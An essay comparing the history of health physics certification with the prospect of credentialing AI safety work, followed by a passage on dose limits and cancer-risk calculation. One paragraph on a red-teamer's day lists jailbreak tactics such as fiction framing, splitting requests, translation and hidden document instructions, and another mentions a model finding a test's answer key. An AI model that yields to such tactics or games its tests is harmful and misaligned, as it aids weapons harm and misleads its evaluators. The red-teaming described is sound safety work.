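# Could AI safety work become a credentialed profession like radiation protection?

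## Radiation protection, AI safety work and kinds of credential

Health physics is the profession of protecting people and the environment from ionising radiation, which carries enough energy to damage living tissue. This radiation includes X-rays, gamma rays and the particles that radioactive materials give off. According to the Health Physics Society's *The Profession*, the name dates from 1942, when a group of physicists at the first nuclear reactor became responsible for protecting project workers and the public. Health physicists now work in hospitals, power stations, weapons plants, universities and government. In the United States, they can take examinations to become a Certified Health Physicist (CHP), a voluntary credential.

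AI safety work is less settled as a profession than radiation protection and covers several occupations that developed separately. Red-teamers attack or misuse an AI system on purpose to find its failures before others do. Evaluators measure what a system can do and how it behaves. AI auditors check a system or its developer against a law or standard and report the result. Trust-and-safety staff write, apply and enforce a service's rules on harmful content and conduct. Credentials exist for parts of this work, but the four groups have no common training or examination.

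### Dose and the sievert

Health physicists measure exposure as dose. The absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in tissue divided by the tissue's mass, in joules per kilogram. The harm also depends on the kind of radiation and the organ exposed, so the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, publishes a set of weights for each. The radiation weight is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles. The organ weights add up to 1 for the whole body, and the lungs have a weight of 0.12. Health physicists multiply each organ's absorbed dose by both weights and add the results to get a dose in sieverts (Sv), or more often in millisieverts (mSv), since one sievert is a very large dose. If a worker breathes in dust that delivers 0.001 joules per kilogram to the lungs as alpha particles, the dose is 0.001 × 20 × 0.12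 = 0.0024 Sv, or 2.4 mSv, roughly what a person receives in a year from natural sources. The same energy from gamma rays would give 0.12 mSv. Because these doses are all on one scale, a person's doses from different sources, months and employers can be added into a single figure.

### A working day in radiation protection

The holder of a radioactive-materials licence must appoint a qualified radiation safety officer to run its protection programme. In a hospital, this is often a health physicist. Shawn Pickett, a former hospital officer, describes the routine in *What is a Radiation Safety Officer?*, a guide from LANDAUER, which sells radiation badges and safety-officer services. Pickett began each day by checking for overnight incidents, such as a "seed" (a small radioactive source that doctors place in a tumour) that had come loose or gone missing. Pickett then visited the departments,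 partly so that people would know whom to call. Less often, officers read the reports from dosimeters, the badges that record each worker's dose, and apply for changes to the hospital's licence. Many officers do this work alongside another job, such as nuclear medicine technologist.

Some radiation protection work directly involves patients. Duke University's *Patient Care Responsibilities* lists patient care duties of radiation safety staff at the university's hospital. They tell patients who have taken radioactive drugs how to reduce their families' exposure. They also prepare treatment rooms to limit contamination, clean the rooms after patients leave, and help assess the risk to a fetus when a pregnant woman needs a scan.

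At a reactor, according to the Health Physics Society, a health physicist may review monitoring data for as many as 2,000 permanent employees and supervise 70 to 80 technicians and other professionals. The daily paperwork includes surveys of radiation levels around the site, laboratory results, and records of dose from sources outside and inside the body. The health physicist also buys and maintains instruments, writes procedures and runs emergency drills.

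Governments also employ health physicists as inspectors. The Iowa Department of Administrative Services' *Health Physicist 1* lists inspecting licensed and registered radiological facilities first among the job's duties, and a job description from the Washington Office of Financial Management includes checking hospitals' X-ray equipment, radioactive sources and working practices. So the officer responsible for radiation safety at a hospital and the inspector who visits it can belong to the same profession, with the same training and even the same credential.

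### A working day in AI safety

A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail. They might test whether a chatbot will give instructions for a weapon, first by asking outright, then by disguising the request as fiction, splitting it over several messages, translating it, or hiding it in a document the system will read. They report what works, engineers change the system, and the red-teamer tries again.

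An evaluator works more like an experimenter. The evaluator builds or chooses a set of tasks, runs the model on them many times, scores the results and reads the transcripts for signs that the score is misleading, such as the model having found the answer key. The evaluator then writes up what the model managed to do and under what conditions.

An AI auditor starts from a list of requirements, asks the company for documents, interviews its staff, samples its records and sometimes repeats its tests. The auditor then reports whether the company meets each requirement. A trust-and-safety analyst works through a queue of user reports and automatic alerts, decides whether each case breaks the service's rules, and removes content, suspends accounts or reports threats to the police. Some analysts also rewrite the rules to cover new kinds of abuse.

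In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, Bogen (2025) found people using "auditing", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and argued that the confusion leaves stakeholders expecting different things from the same exercise. Bogen also distinguishes two purposes of red-teaming. A company needs a broad mix of testers, free to use the system in realistic ways, to discover harms that nobody foresaw, but it may do better with specialists who follow a set protocol when it is testing a known safeguard. An examination could cover safeguard testing fairly naturally. It is much less clear what it would cover in harm discovery, where common training might even narrow what testers think to try.

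The occupations also differ in whom they check.

| Occupation | Usual employers | What they check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation safety officer | Hospitals, power companies, manufacturers, universities | Their own employer's use of radiation |
| Government health physicist | State and federal regulators | Other organisations' use of radiation |
| Red-teamer | AI developers, security firms, contractors | Their employer's system if in-house, a client's if not |
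| Evaluator | AI developers, testing organisations, government institutes | Their employer's system if in-house, other developers' systems if not |
| AI auditor | Audit and consulting firms, nonprofits, internal audit departments | Usually another organisation |
| Trust-and-safety analyst | Online platforms, AI developers, outsourcing firms | Mainly users of their employer's or client's service |

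Unlike the others, a trust-and-safety analyst spends most of the day judging customers, and reviews the employer's own product only in cases such as a chatbot itself writing forbidden material. For the other roles, Bogen measures independence by whether the developer decides which systems an assessor may examine, which questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public. Insiders have little independence but the best access, and can often do the most thorough work. A radiation safety officer is in the same position.

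### Kinds of credential

People use the words for credentials loosely as well, and the differences decide what an employer or a regulator can rely on.

| Credential | Who holds it | What it means | Can one work without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate of training | A person | The holder completed a particular course | Yes, unless a rule demands the training |
| Certification | A person | A professional body found that the holder meets its standard of knowledge and experience | Yes |
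| Registration | A person or firm | The holder is on an official list | No, where the law requires registration |
| Licence | A person or organisation | The government permits the activity | No |
| Accreditation | An organisation | A recognised authority found the organisation competent and impartial | Yes, unless a law or customer demands it |

Radiation protection has all five. Several American providers run safety officer courses, most of them 40 hours long, and participants who complete one can receive a certificate of training. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* distinguishes certificates that require participants to pass a test on the course from certificates of attendance, which require only participation.

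The CHP is a certification. The American Board of Health Physics tests candidates' knowledge, wherever they acquired it. Hospitals can appoint a safety officer who lacks the CHP. The Health Physics Society describes certification for that post as "often highly recommended", which suggests that employers prefer it.

In New Mexico, for example, a firm or person needs a valid state registration to service radiation-producing equipment, according to the New Mexico Environment Department, which has more than 300 registrants. The department's *Registering to Provide Radiological Services* (2022) lists categories that include badge services and "qualified experts" in health physics.

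Vanderbilt Clarksville Hospital in Tennessee works under state licences. The introduction to its *VCH Radiation Safety Manual* (2026) puts the safety officer in charge of the radiation safety programme, but the hospital, not the officer, holds the licence. This matters for any comparison with AI because it shows that a government can license a dangerous activity and require a qualified person to be involved without licensing the occupation.

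Accreditation applies to the laboratories that read workers' radiation badges. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, accredits them through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. According to NIST's *Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry LAP*, federal rules require licensees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to use an accredited processor. Although the programme is voluntary, a laboratory that wants those licensees as customers therefore has little choice but to join.

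Credential labels can be misleading elsewhere too. Registration in its plain form means giving the state a name and address, with no proof of skill, according to the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022). New Mexico checks education and experience before it registers anyone, so its registration is close to a licence. The association gives the example of a "certified nurse aide", whose certification works like a licence because an aide usually cannot do the job in an American nursing home without it. Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR, 2025) also warns that state labels can mislead. For both AI and radiation, it is safer to classify a credential by what a person may not do without it than by its label.

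Two international standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) apply to the organisations behind these credentials. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026) is the third edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. It sets requirements for impartiality, the body's relation to any training, examinations, periodic recertification, appeals and the withdrawal of certificates. The new edition replaces one from 2012 and adds rules for certifying bodies that use AI in their own work. The standard governs procedure, so each certification scheme still needs its own account of what a competent person must know. For AI safety work, somebody in the field would have to write that account.

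ISO/IEC 17025 is the counterpart for testing and calibration laboratories. In July 2026 A2LA, an American accrediting body, accredited LANDAUER's calibration facility in Illinois under this standard to expose personal dosimeters to known amounts of radiation. A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) gives a range and a margin of uncertainty for each type of radiation. An accredited AI-testing laboratory would have to state something similar for its own measurements.

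Whether the state should go as far as a licence is a separate matter. OPLR begins by asking what harm a well-meaning but untrained person would probably do in the job. It then looks for other oversight, and counts a large, sophisticated employer as a reason for lighter regulation. Nebraska's test, which the National Governors Association reproduces, has four conditions for a licence:

- enough potential harm to the public
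- practitioners who work independently and whom nobody can supervise closely
- work that a law can define clearly
- tasks that are not mostly open to everyone already

AI safety work probably meets the first condition, since a missed failure in a widely used system could hurt many people. It does badly on the rest, because most of these workers have managers inside large companies, their job titles overlap, and anyone with an account can try to make a chatbot misbehave. The point about employers is weaker than it looks, because OPLR has in mind a firm that supervises staff who serve its customers, while a safety worker often protects people outside the firm from risks that the firm has a commercial reason to take.

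### What makes an occupation a profession

A profession needs more than credentials. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical sequence. People start doing the work full time, then set up training schools, form an association, campaign for legal protection and adopt a code of ethics. Trappenburg and Noordegraaf, in *Fighting the Enemy Within?*, draw three main principles from Wilensky's article: specialised knowledge, an ideal of service and autonomy. Specialised knowledge and the ideal of service support autonomy. If only doctors can judge a doctor's work, the public has to rely on their judgement, and will accept this only if it believes that they put patients first.

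Andrew Abbott's 1988 book *The System of Professions* gives more weight to competition between professions over who may deal with which problems. Professions gain an advantage from knowledge abstract enough to apply to new cases. A later review of the book, also called *The system of professions*, recounts how library cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, became clerical work after librarians reduced it to rules.

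Together, the two accounts suggest four criteria: a body of knowledge, control of entry, a code enforced by discipline, and work that the law or the public reserves for the occupation. Health physics meets them unevenly. Its knowledge covers subjects from physics to physiology, and its board decides who may be a CHP, but the law requires only that safety officers be qualified, not that they hold that credential.

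For AI safety work, the body of knowledge may be the hardest of the four. Looking back on the article in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) said its most original theme was that a claim to exclusive work needs knowledge that is neither so general that laymen share it nor so specific that someone can easily program it. AI safety work is vulnerable on both counts. Judging whether an answer is harmful can look like common sense, and developers already use software to generate attacks and score tests. That leaves the skills in between, such as knowing when a test result is misleading. Wilensky thought that people learn such skills partly from books and partly from supervised practice.

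He expected very few occupations to reach the authority of medicine or law. His survey of 490 professors, lawyers and engineers suggested that working in a bureaucracy weakens the ideal of service more than it threatens autonomy. That result is uncomfortable for safety staff employed by companies, in both radiation protection and AI.

### The parts of the radiation system

Health physics does not depend on its credential alone. Seven parts work together, and AI safety work could copy some of them without the others:

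- a limit: the legal maximum dose, with a duty to go lower where the cost is reasonable
- measurement: badges, instruments and accredited laboratories that establish each person's dose
- an officer: the qualified person whom the licence holder must appoint
- a credential: the CHP and the training that regulators accept
- a legal gate: the licence without which an organisation may not hold the material
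- liability: the rules on who pays when protection fails
- independence: inspectors whose salaries the operator does not pay

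## How health physics became a certified profession

Doctors and physicists dealt with radiation injuries for more than forty years before anyone worked full-time on preventing them. Another eighteen years passed before a health physicist could take an examination in the subject.

### X-ray injuries, radium and the first limits

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months some people who worked with the tubes had burned skin and were losing their hair. Some later lost fingers or died of cancer. Kathren and Tarr (1974), in *The Origins of the Health Physics Society*, trace the first organised response to April 1899, when the British Roentgen Society set up a committee to collect evidence of harm. The committee had little data, some of it contradictory, and many people were still convinced that X-rays were harmless. The next formal step came in 1915, when British radiologists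 passed a resolution calling for stringent rules to protect operators. American radiologists set up a standing committee in 1920. Anyone could check compliance with the early rules without measuring radiation. In 1921, for example, a British committee recommended thicknesses of lead shielding and a working day of no more than seven hours.

Radium injured people more slowly. From about 1917, American factories employed young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint. Many shaped their brushes with their lips, swallowing a little radium each time. The radium settled in their bones, and during the 1920s some of the painters developed anaemia, decaying jaws and bone cancer. Five of them sued their employer in New Jersey and settled in 1928. Because the painters had felt nothing at the time of exposure, neither they nor a careful supervisor could have known from experience how much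 radium was dangerous.

In 1928 an international congress of radiologists in Stockholm agreed on a unit, the röntgen, which measures X-rays by the electric charge they release in air. The congress also founded the committee that became the International Commission on Radiological Protection, and an American committee followed in 1929 under the physicist Lauriston Taylor. The unit allowed the committees to set numerical limits. In 1934 they published "tolerance doses", the daily exposure they thought a healthy worker could take without lasting harm. The international limit was 0.2 röntgens a day and the American limit was 0.1. In 1941 the Americans set a limit for radium inside the body, based on measurements of former dial painters.

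None of this created an occupation. The committee members were radiologists and physicists with other jobs, and Kathren and Tarr point out that few people before the war spent even half their time on radiation protection.

### The wartime laboratory

The first group to work full time on radiation protection took charge of it at the first nuclear reactor in 1942. The group was part of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on the American atomic bomb project. It had eight members, including its leader, Ernest Wollan, a specialist in cosmic rays. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they called the work "health physics" partly for secrecy. A plainer name would have hinted at what the laboratory was doing.

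The group inherited the tolerance doses but had few ways to check that workers stayed within them. Some of the project's detectors weighed as much as 20 pounds, according to the National Park Service's *Health Physics*, so nobody could wear one through a shift. Wollan and colleagues developed a film badge that a worker could wear and a technician could read afterwards, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology*.

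From 1944, the bomb project's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, taught radiation protection to young scientists. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the project, later paid for fellowships there. Elda Anderson, who ran the courses from 1949, wanted health physicists to have a profession of their own, and used to ask her students where they thought they would be in ten years.

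The federal government controlled nearly all nuclear work until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and use nuclear material under an AEC licence. The AEC's protection standards for licence holders took effect in 1957. A power company or university that wanted a licence now needed somebody who could keep doses within the limits, so health physicists could find jobs outside the AEC's own laboratories.

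### A society and then a board

Health physicists were already arguing about whether to organise. In 1952 Saul Harris, a former student of Anderson's who worked for New York State, called for a radiation protection society in a letter to the journal *Nucleonics*. The editors saw no need for one, and the secretary of the American Industrial Hygiene Association replied that radiation protection was simply a newly prominent part of occupational health. In June 1955 health physicists held a conference at Ohio State University, the first scientific meeting devoted entirely to their subject. The organisers handed out a leaflet listing ten options, including joining one of four other organisations. Those present voted 180 to 15 to form a new society, with dues of two dollars a year. A year later the members named it the Health Physics Society and adopted its constitution.

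Just before the vote, Taylor had given a talk on who counted as a "qualified expert". Within six months, the committee drafting the membership rules proposed to answer that question by having the Society certify people as radiation safety officers. One motive was that some people were selling bad advice. William McAdams, the certifying board's first chairman, later told his daughter about the trouble unqualified "experts" had caused.

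In recollections published in *From the ABHP Attic* (Bronson 1998), John Healy, an early board member, remembered asking how anyone could meaningfully certify people in so broad a field. Anderson answered that the board would test the basics that all the specialties shared, without vouching for anyone's knowledge of a particular one. It would also try to judge whether a person could learn new things, had good judgement, and would turn down a job they could not handle. The same objection applies to AI safety work, where a red-teamer and an auditor may have even less in common than a reactor specialist and a hospital specialist. Anderson's answer is probably the best one available there too, but it depends on the occupations sharing some basics.

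The Society's directors appointed a temporary American Board of Health Physics on 8 November 1958. Its five members had to decide what made a health physicist competent, so they reviewed the backgrounds of 100 people whom the field already regarded as competent. They used these to draw up minimum requirements, which they sent to the Society's members for comment. An open discussion in June 1959 showed general support, and the directors formally established the Board on 29 October 1959.

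The American Board of Health Physics still had to become a legal entity before it could certify anyone. According to Moeller (1972), in *History of the American Board of Health Physics*, New York's Department of State refused to incorporate the Board until the state's education department, which licensed the professions, had investigated and approved it. That took until December 1960. State officials told the Board informally that New York had never before allowed a private group to license or certify professionals.

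### The first certificates

Fifteen candidates took the American Board of Health Physics' first examination in Boston in June 1960, and eleven passed. By the end of that year, 196 people held the Board's certificate, according to its first annual report. The results of a second examination in December were not yet in, so at least 185 of the 196 had been certified without passing an examination.

The Board had offered certificates to all 100 people whose careers it had studied, and 80 accepted. It waived the examination, the investigation and the fee for six senior figures, including Taylor, the Board's vice-president, and Karl Morgan, one of the original eight in Chicago. Other applicants had until the end of 1960 to ask for an exemption. The Board used a points system to compare their education and experience, and every member had to agree. The American Board of Health Physics (1960) had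 decided that neither the certificates nor any publicity would distinguish those who took the examination from those who did not.

New professions often begin by certifying their founders without a test, mostly for practical reasons. *Continuing Education Committee Activities and Other Stuff* (Willison, 2010) includes an account by McAdams's daughter, who was thirteen when he paid her to stick gold seals on the certificates, including his own, which he had signed himself. She recalls him giving the simplest reason, that the founders were the experts and nobody else was qualified to assess them. A certificate also has little prestige for newcomers if the best-known people in the field don't hold it, and those people have little to gain from a test they might fail. Employers, too, would rather not have a test show that many of their experienced staff are unqualified.

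The drawback is that the founders' careers come to define competence. In health physics, those careers were unusually alike, and all but two of the Society's first thirteen permanent officers and directors came from the AEC or its laboratories and projects. Moeller's figures from about 1970 suggest that the certificate still appealed mainly to people with that background. Only 2% of applicants worked in hospitals, and candidates' average marks in X-ray safety ranked seventeenth out of twenty subjects, even though X-rays were on the syllabus. Moeller's explanation was that health physicists had spent the past decade on the nuclear industry's problems. If the first holders of an AI credential all came from three or four large developers, it could easily end up with a similar gap, perhaps in trust and safety.

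### The examination and the experience rule

The early examinations were made up of essay questions. In 1968 the Board made Part I multiple-choice and opened it to younger health physicists, who could take it years before they had the experience required for Part II. Around 1970 the Board also interviewed about 30% of candidates, usually because their marks were borderline or their background was unclear. The examination still has two parts, and the American Board of Health Physics (2025) sets out the current rules in its prospectus.

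| | Part I | Part II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it tests | Fundamentals | Judgement and applied work |
| Format | 150 multiple-choice questions in 3 hours | 6 compulsory questions and 4 chosen from 8, in 6 hours |
| Usual pass mark | 95 of 150 | 469 of 700 points |
| Experience needed | None with a relevant master's degree, otherwise 1 or 2 years | 6 years, at least 3 of them in applied health physics |
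| Fees | $250, plus the test centre's charge | $750 |

A candidate who passes one part has seven years to pass the other. A master's degree can replace one of the six years of experience and a doctorate two, but the Board counts only professional work towards the rest. Evaluating a measurement and acting on it qualifies, as does designing a facility's safety programme, but taking the measurement is considered technician's work. Candidates for Part II must also submit a report, written entirely or mostly by themselves, to show this kind of judgement. They need references from their supervisor and two other people, and normally one of the three must be a CHP.

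An AI version of this rule would also have to distinguish taking measurements from doing professional work. Running a standard set of test prompts looks like measurement, and deciding whether the results justify releasing a model looks like professional work, but much of what an evaluator does falls between the two. Confidentiality would also be a problem. The Board accepts redacted reports if enough is left to assess, but an evaluator at an AI developer might struggle to get permission to submit even that much.

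The Board began certifying health physicists before it had an examination, and it gave its syllabus a systematic basis only in the mid-1980s, about 25 years after the first examination. It spent three years studying in detail what health physicists do, with the help of about 100 certified ones. According to the American Board of Health Physics' *ABHP Exam Preparation*, they rated the importance of each subject and how serious it would be not to know it. The Board used these ratings to set five domains, which now make up fixed shares of the questions: measurements and instruments (25%), standards and requirements (20%), hazards and controls (20%), operations and procedures (20%), and fundamentals and education (15%). Later surveys changed little.

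Past candidates told the Board that they studied for an average of 300 hours, yet most candidates fail Part II in a typical year. The pass rates below come from the *1995 ABHP Certification Exam Results* (1996), the *1996 ABHP Certification Exam Results* and a later summary (2008), all published by the American Academy of Health Physics, the certified health physicists' own organisation. Health Physics News' *CHP Corner* (2015) is the other source.

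| Year | Part I | Part II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 49% | 19% |
| 1996 | 38% | 59% |
| 2005 | 56% | 20% |
| 2006 | 46% | 39% |
| 2007 | 49% | 32% |
| 2014 | 47% | 31% |

The Part II pass rate tripled between 1995 and 1996. I doubt the candidates improved that much in a year, so I think most of the change came from the exam or the marking. The Academy and the Board were worried enough about the 1995 result to review it. In 2000 the Board stopped releasing old Part II questions so that it could reuse the ones that had worked well. Three people now mark each answer independently against a model solution, and they meet to settle any large differences.

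Certification takes a lot of work for a small profession. The American Board of Health Physics estimates that writing, running and marking Part II of its exam takes about 2,000 hours a year. *Activities of the American Board of Health Physics* (Miller, 2016) reports that 94 people took Part II in 2015. With that many candidates, the work comes to about 21 hours each, presumably done mostly by people with other jobs.

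### Renewal, the reactor specialty and technologists

At first a certificate lasted for life. In 1974 the Board decided to check whether holders were keeping up with the field, and it began a renewal programme in 1977. According to Myers (1980), in *Annual Newsletter*, holders originally had to remain active in the profession and earn at least 16 credits every four years from approved courses and meetings. People certified before 1978 had to renew by the start of 1982 or lose their active status. This partly corrected the exemptions of 1960, since the founders now had to take courses like everybody else, although they still did not have to take the examination. The four-year cycle continues today. The Board can also revoke a certificate for breaking its standards of professional responsibility.

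In 1978, after more than three years of discussion, the Board added a specialty certificate in power reactor health physics. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the people most likely to want the new certificate were busy with the aftermath. Only five candidates took that year's examination, and none passed outright. Two others, who already held the general certificate, received the specialty based on their experience. The Board dropped the specialty in 1993 and renewed its holders' certificates on the same terms as everyone else's. Reactors are now one of the optional topics in Part II, an arrangement closer to Anderson's original idea of a single certificate for a broad field.

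Technologists, who take most of the measurements, have a separate credential. The Board helped create the National Registry of Radiation Protection Technologists, which incorporated in April 1976 and admits people who pass its examination. Despite its name, the registry works as a certification, because technologists can do the job without being on it. Having separate credentials lets the Board keep its experience rule strict while still giving technologists a credential to work toward.

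### How far employers and the law rely on the certificate

The Board had certified 542 people by the end of 1970 and counted 683 holders in 1980. The United States had about 1,300 holders in 2020 and Canada has about 40, according to the American Academy of Health Physics' *Expert's Take* (2025). The Health Physics Society (2024) had 2,808 members that October, so after more than sixty years of certification, many health physicists still work without the certificate.

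Employers differ on whether to require the certificate. In a survey of holders in the American Academy of Health Physics' *The CHP Corner* (2025), 32% said that their employer required it, 41% that it was recommended and 27% that it was not required. The survey was small and asked only people who already had the certificate, so the share of all health physics jobs that require it is probably lower. Christopher Malcolmson, who directs health physics at McMaster University in Canada, says that people don't pursue the certificate if jobs don't require it, and employers can't require it if too few people have it. To avoid this problem, McMaster hires graduates without the certificate under contracts that require them to pursue it once they have enough experience. Malcolmson also complains that the examination tests American regulations, which Canadians have to learn but will never apply. The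 technologists' registry solved that problem years ago by replacing the regulatory questions in a Canadian version. AI rules also differ between countries, so an examination on them would have the same problem.

The certificate entered the law piecemeal. Moeller reports that by about 1970 several state health departments required the directors of their radiation programmes to be certified, and many states and larger cities required it of the people on their approved lists for radiation surveys. Two national standards bodies gave the Board's certificate as an example of what made someone a "qualified expert", the phrase Taylor had questioned in 1955. The certificate gave officials a convenient way to define competence without testing anyone themselves, but it did not become a licence to practise.

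In 1979 a petitioner named Victor Anderson asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's licensing work, to go further and certify health physics staff itself, at five levels. His main reason was that managers could pressure staff to follow bad practices. The American Board of Health Physics (1979) opposed the idea, telling the NRC that the existing certificate and registry were more than adequate and that duplicating them would serve no useful purpose. The existing credentials may have been adequate for testing knowledge, but the Board had its own position to protect, and its letter did not address Anderson's concern about pressure.

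One of the profession's founders shared the petitioner's worry. In Bronson's collection, Morgan recalls having two aims as a Board member in the 1960s. One was to balance theory with applied work, and Morgan thought the Board had done this well. The other, which an examination can do little to achieve, was to make sure that health physicists saw protecting people as their first duty. Morgan thought the Board had mostly failed at this, because many health physicists evidently put protecting their employer first.

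### Medical physics

Medical physicists calibrate and check the machines that hospitals use for scans and radiotherapy. They took a different route to certification from health physicists, although some of the same people were involved. In the 1920s nobody taught the subject formally, and most practitioners learned on the job in radiotherapy departments. Radiologists depended on the physicists' calculations, and an error could injure a patient. In 1934 the Radiological Society of North America began to certify the physicists, and in 1947 the American Board of Radiology, which already certified the doctors, took over. Podgorsak, Stickel and colleagues (2026), in *Focus on MP*, date the board's first group of certified physicists to November 1947 and its first formal examinations to 1949, so here too the first certificates came before the examination. That first group included Karl Morgan.

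The radiology board's programme for medical physicists has since grown much larger than the health physicists' one. More than 10,000 medical physicists hold its certificate or are working towards it. Unlike the health physicists' programme, it also moved towards specialties. In the 1970s, as scanners and treatment machines became more complicated, the board replaced its general certificate with separate ones for diagnosis, therapy and nuclear medicine. A specialty probably lasts when employers hire for it separately, as hospitals do for radiotherapy.

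Certification has more legal support here, although the support is patchy. Florida, Hawaii, New York and Texas license medical physicists. Most other states only register them. *The History of Medical Physics Certification* (Frey, 2020) calls registration generally ineffective because states often accept poorly qualified people. Frey was an official of the radiology board and had an interest in making certification look essential, but the complaint is reasonable for any register with low entry standards. At the federal level, the NRC lists the certificates it recognises under its rules for the medical use of radioactive material. Some of them must carry the words "RSO Eligible", meaning that the holder can qualify as a radiation safety officer. The NRC can also stop recognising a board's certificates, and it does not accept those that the American Board of Radiology issued after 2023.

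### Whether the order of events mattered

Health physics began with radiation injuries, then gained a unit for measuring radiation, an exposure limit, an employer, a professional society, a certification exam and finally some legal recognition. Medical physics began with the same injuries and the same unit but went through some of the later steps in a different order.

| Step | Health physics | Medical physics |
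| --- | --- | --- |
| First known injuries | 1890s | 1890s |
| Agreed unit | 1928 | 1928 |
| Daily limit for workers | 1934 | 1934 |
| First regular employers | Atomic bomb project, 1942 | Hospitals, by the 1920s |
| Certification | 1960 | 1934 |
| A society of its own | 1955–56 | 1958 |
| Legal recognition | Some state and city rules by about 1970 | Licences in four states and federal recognition of some certificates |

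Setting a numerical exposure limit required a unit of radiation, but people could write useful rules without either. Radiologists were specifying lead shielding and working hours years before they had the röntgen, and AI developers can similarly require tests and sign-offs before anyone agrees on how to measure risk. Medical physicists did not need a limit to certify people either, because the first certificates appeared in the same year as the first tolerance doses and served mainly to protect patients.

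Whether harm must come first is harder to judge. Injuries alone led to little change for thirty years. But the Chicago group was at work before the first reactor started up in December 1942, so a profession can organise ahead of a new danger. The group already had four decades of burns and cancers to learn from, though, and everyone on the project accepted that radiation could kill. People who work on the most severe AI risks have much less evidence of past harm, and many of their colleagues dispute the danger.

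A profession can have an examination before it has its own society. An established, related profession certified medical physicists for 24 years before they had a society of their own. AI auditors or red-teamers could likewise be certified by a body that already certifies financial auditors or security testers, though another profession would then decide what they should know.

Legal recognition can come before or after a profession creates its own certificate. Frey notes that most American states had good licensing schemes for doctors by 1915, before the first specialty board existed. In health physics, the AEC first placed duties on employers, which created demand for competent people. Officials began to name the certificate in their rules only after it existed. This order seems easier for AI, because a law requiring certified evaluators now would have no certificate to name.

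The wartime project would be the hardest part of this history to repeat. A single government employer gathered the first health physicists, trained their successors and paid for much of their education. Almost 65% of the pre-1970 certification candidates who had attended graduate school did so with federal money meant for radiation specialists. By the time health physicists wrote a certification examination, many of them had taken the same courses at Oak Ridge, often from the same teachers. AI safety workers come from many fields and work for competing companies, so whoever writes their first examination will have to start by getting them to agree on what the subject is.

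## Dose limits and limits on AI risk

For burns and some other injuries, a dose limit roughly separates safe doses from dangerous ones. For cancer, the risk rises with dose, and regulators have chosen where to set the limit. The duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) has applied below that limit, but since 2025 the American government has been trying to remove it.

### Harm with a threshold and harm without one

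A large dose of radiation kills so many cells that tissue stops working properly, which is how early X-ray workers got burns and lost their hair. Such injuries appear only above a threshold dose and get worse as the dose rises, so regulators can estimate the threshold and set a limit a safety margin below it. Anyone who stays below the limit should avoid these injuries.

Even these limits depend on evidence that changes. American radiation workers may receive 150 mSv a year to the lens of the eye, where radiation can cause cataracts. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) now puts the threshold for cataracts at about 500 mSv. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, defends the American limit as less than half the new threshold. But the limit is annual and damage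 to the lens can build up, so a worker who received the full amount every year would pass 500 mSv in the fourth year. The NRC also concedes that cataracts may have no threshold.

Radiation can damage the DNA of a single cell, which may grow into a tumour years later. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but no more severe. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model assumes that this risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose.

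The main evidence comes from atomic bomb survivors, whose cancer risk rises in proportion to dose from about 100 mSv upwards. Below that, any extra cancers are too few to distinguish from those that occur anyway. If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk stays proportional to dose at low doses, predicts about 6 extra deaths from cancer. About 2,000 of them will die of solid cancers anyway, and that number could easily vary by 40 in either direction by chance. In 1991 the NRC adopted the model as a matter of policy, because nobody had convincing evidence of a threshold.

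### Three principles and the current limits

Without a safe threshold, no dose limit above zero can remove the risk of cancer, so radiation protection combines three principles. Justification means that an activity must do more good than harm. Optimisation, the ICRP's name for the ALARA duty, means that people should reduce doses as far as is reasonable, given economic and social factors. Limitation means that nobody's dose may exceed the legal maximum, however useful the work.

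| Yearly limit | United States (NRC) | ICRP recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers, whole body | 50 mSv | 20 mSv averaged over five years, and never more than 50 mSv in one year |
| Workers, lens of the eye | 150 mSv | 20 mSv averaged over five years, and never more than 50 mSv in one year |
| Workers, skin | 500 mSv | 500 mSv |
| Members of the public, whole body | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |

The ICRP lowered its whole-body dose limit for workers from 50 to 20 mSv around 1990. The NRC kept its limit at 50 mSv, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to work on a lower one. Two groups of experts with much the same evidence can arrive at limits that differ by a factor of 2.5, because the choice also depends on how much risk they think a worker should accept.

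### From a yearly dose to a cancer risk

The linear model makes that risk easy to calculate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022) uses the Environmental Protection Agency's coefficient of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ cancer deaths per person-rem. A rem, the older American unit of dose, equals 10 mSv, so each millisievert adds a 5.8 in 100,000 risk of death from cancer.

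A technician who receives 2 mSv a year at work for 40 years accumulates 80 mSv, or 8 rem. At a risk of 0.00058 per rem, that dose adds about 0.5 percentage points to the technician's chance of dying from cancer. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so the technician's risk rises from roughly 20% to 20.5%.

| Dose each year | Dose over 40 years | Added risk of fatal cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
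| 2 mSv | 80 mSv | 0.5% |
| 20 mSv (ICRP average limit) | 800 mSv | 4.6% |
| 50 mSv (US limit) | 2,000 mSv | 11.6% |

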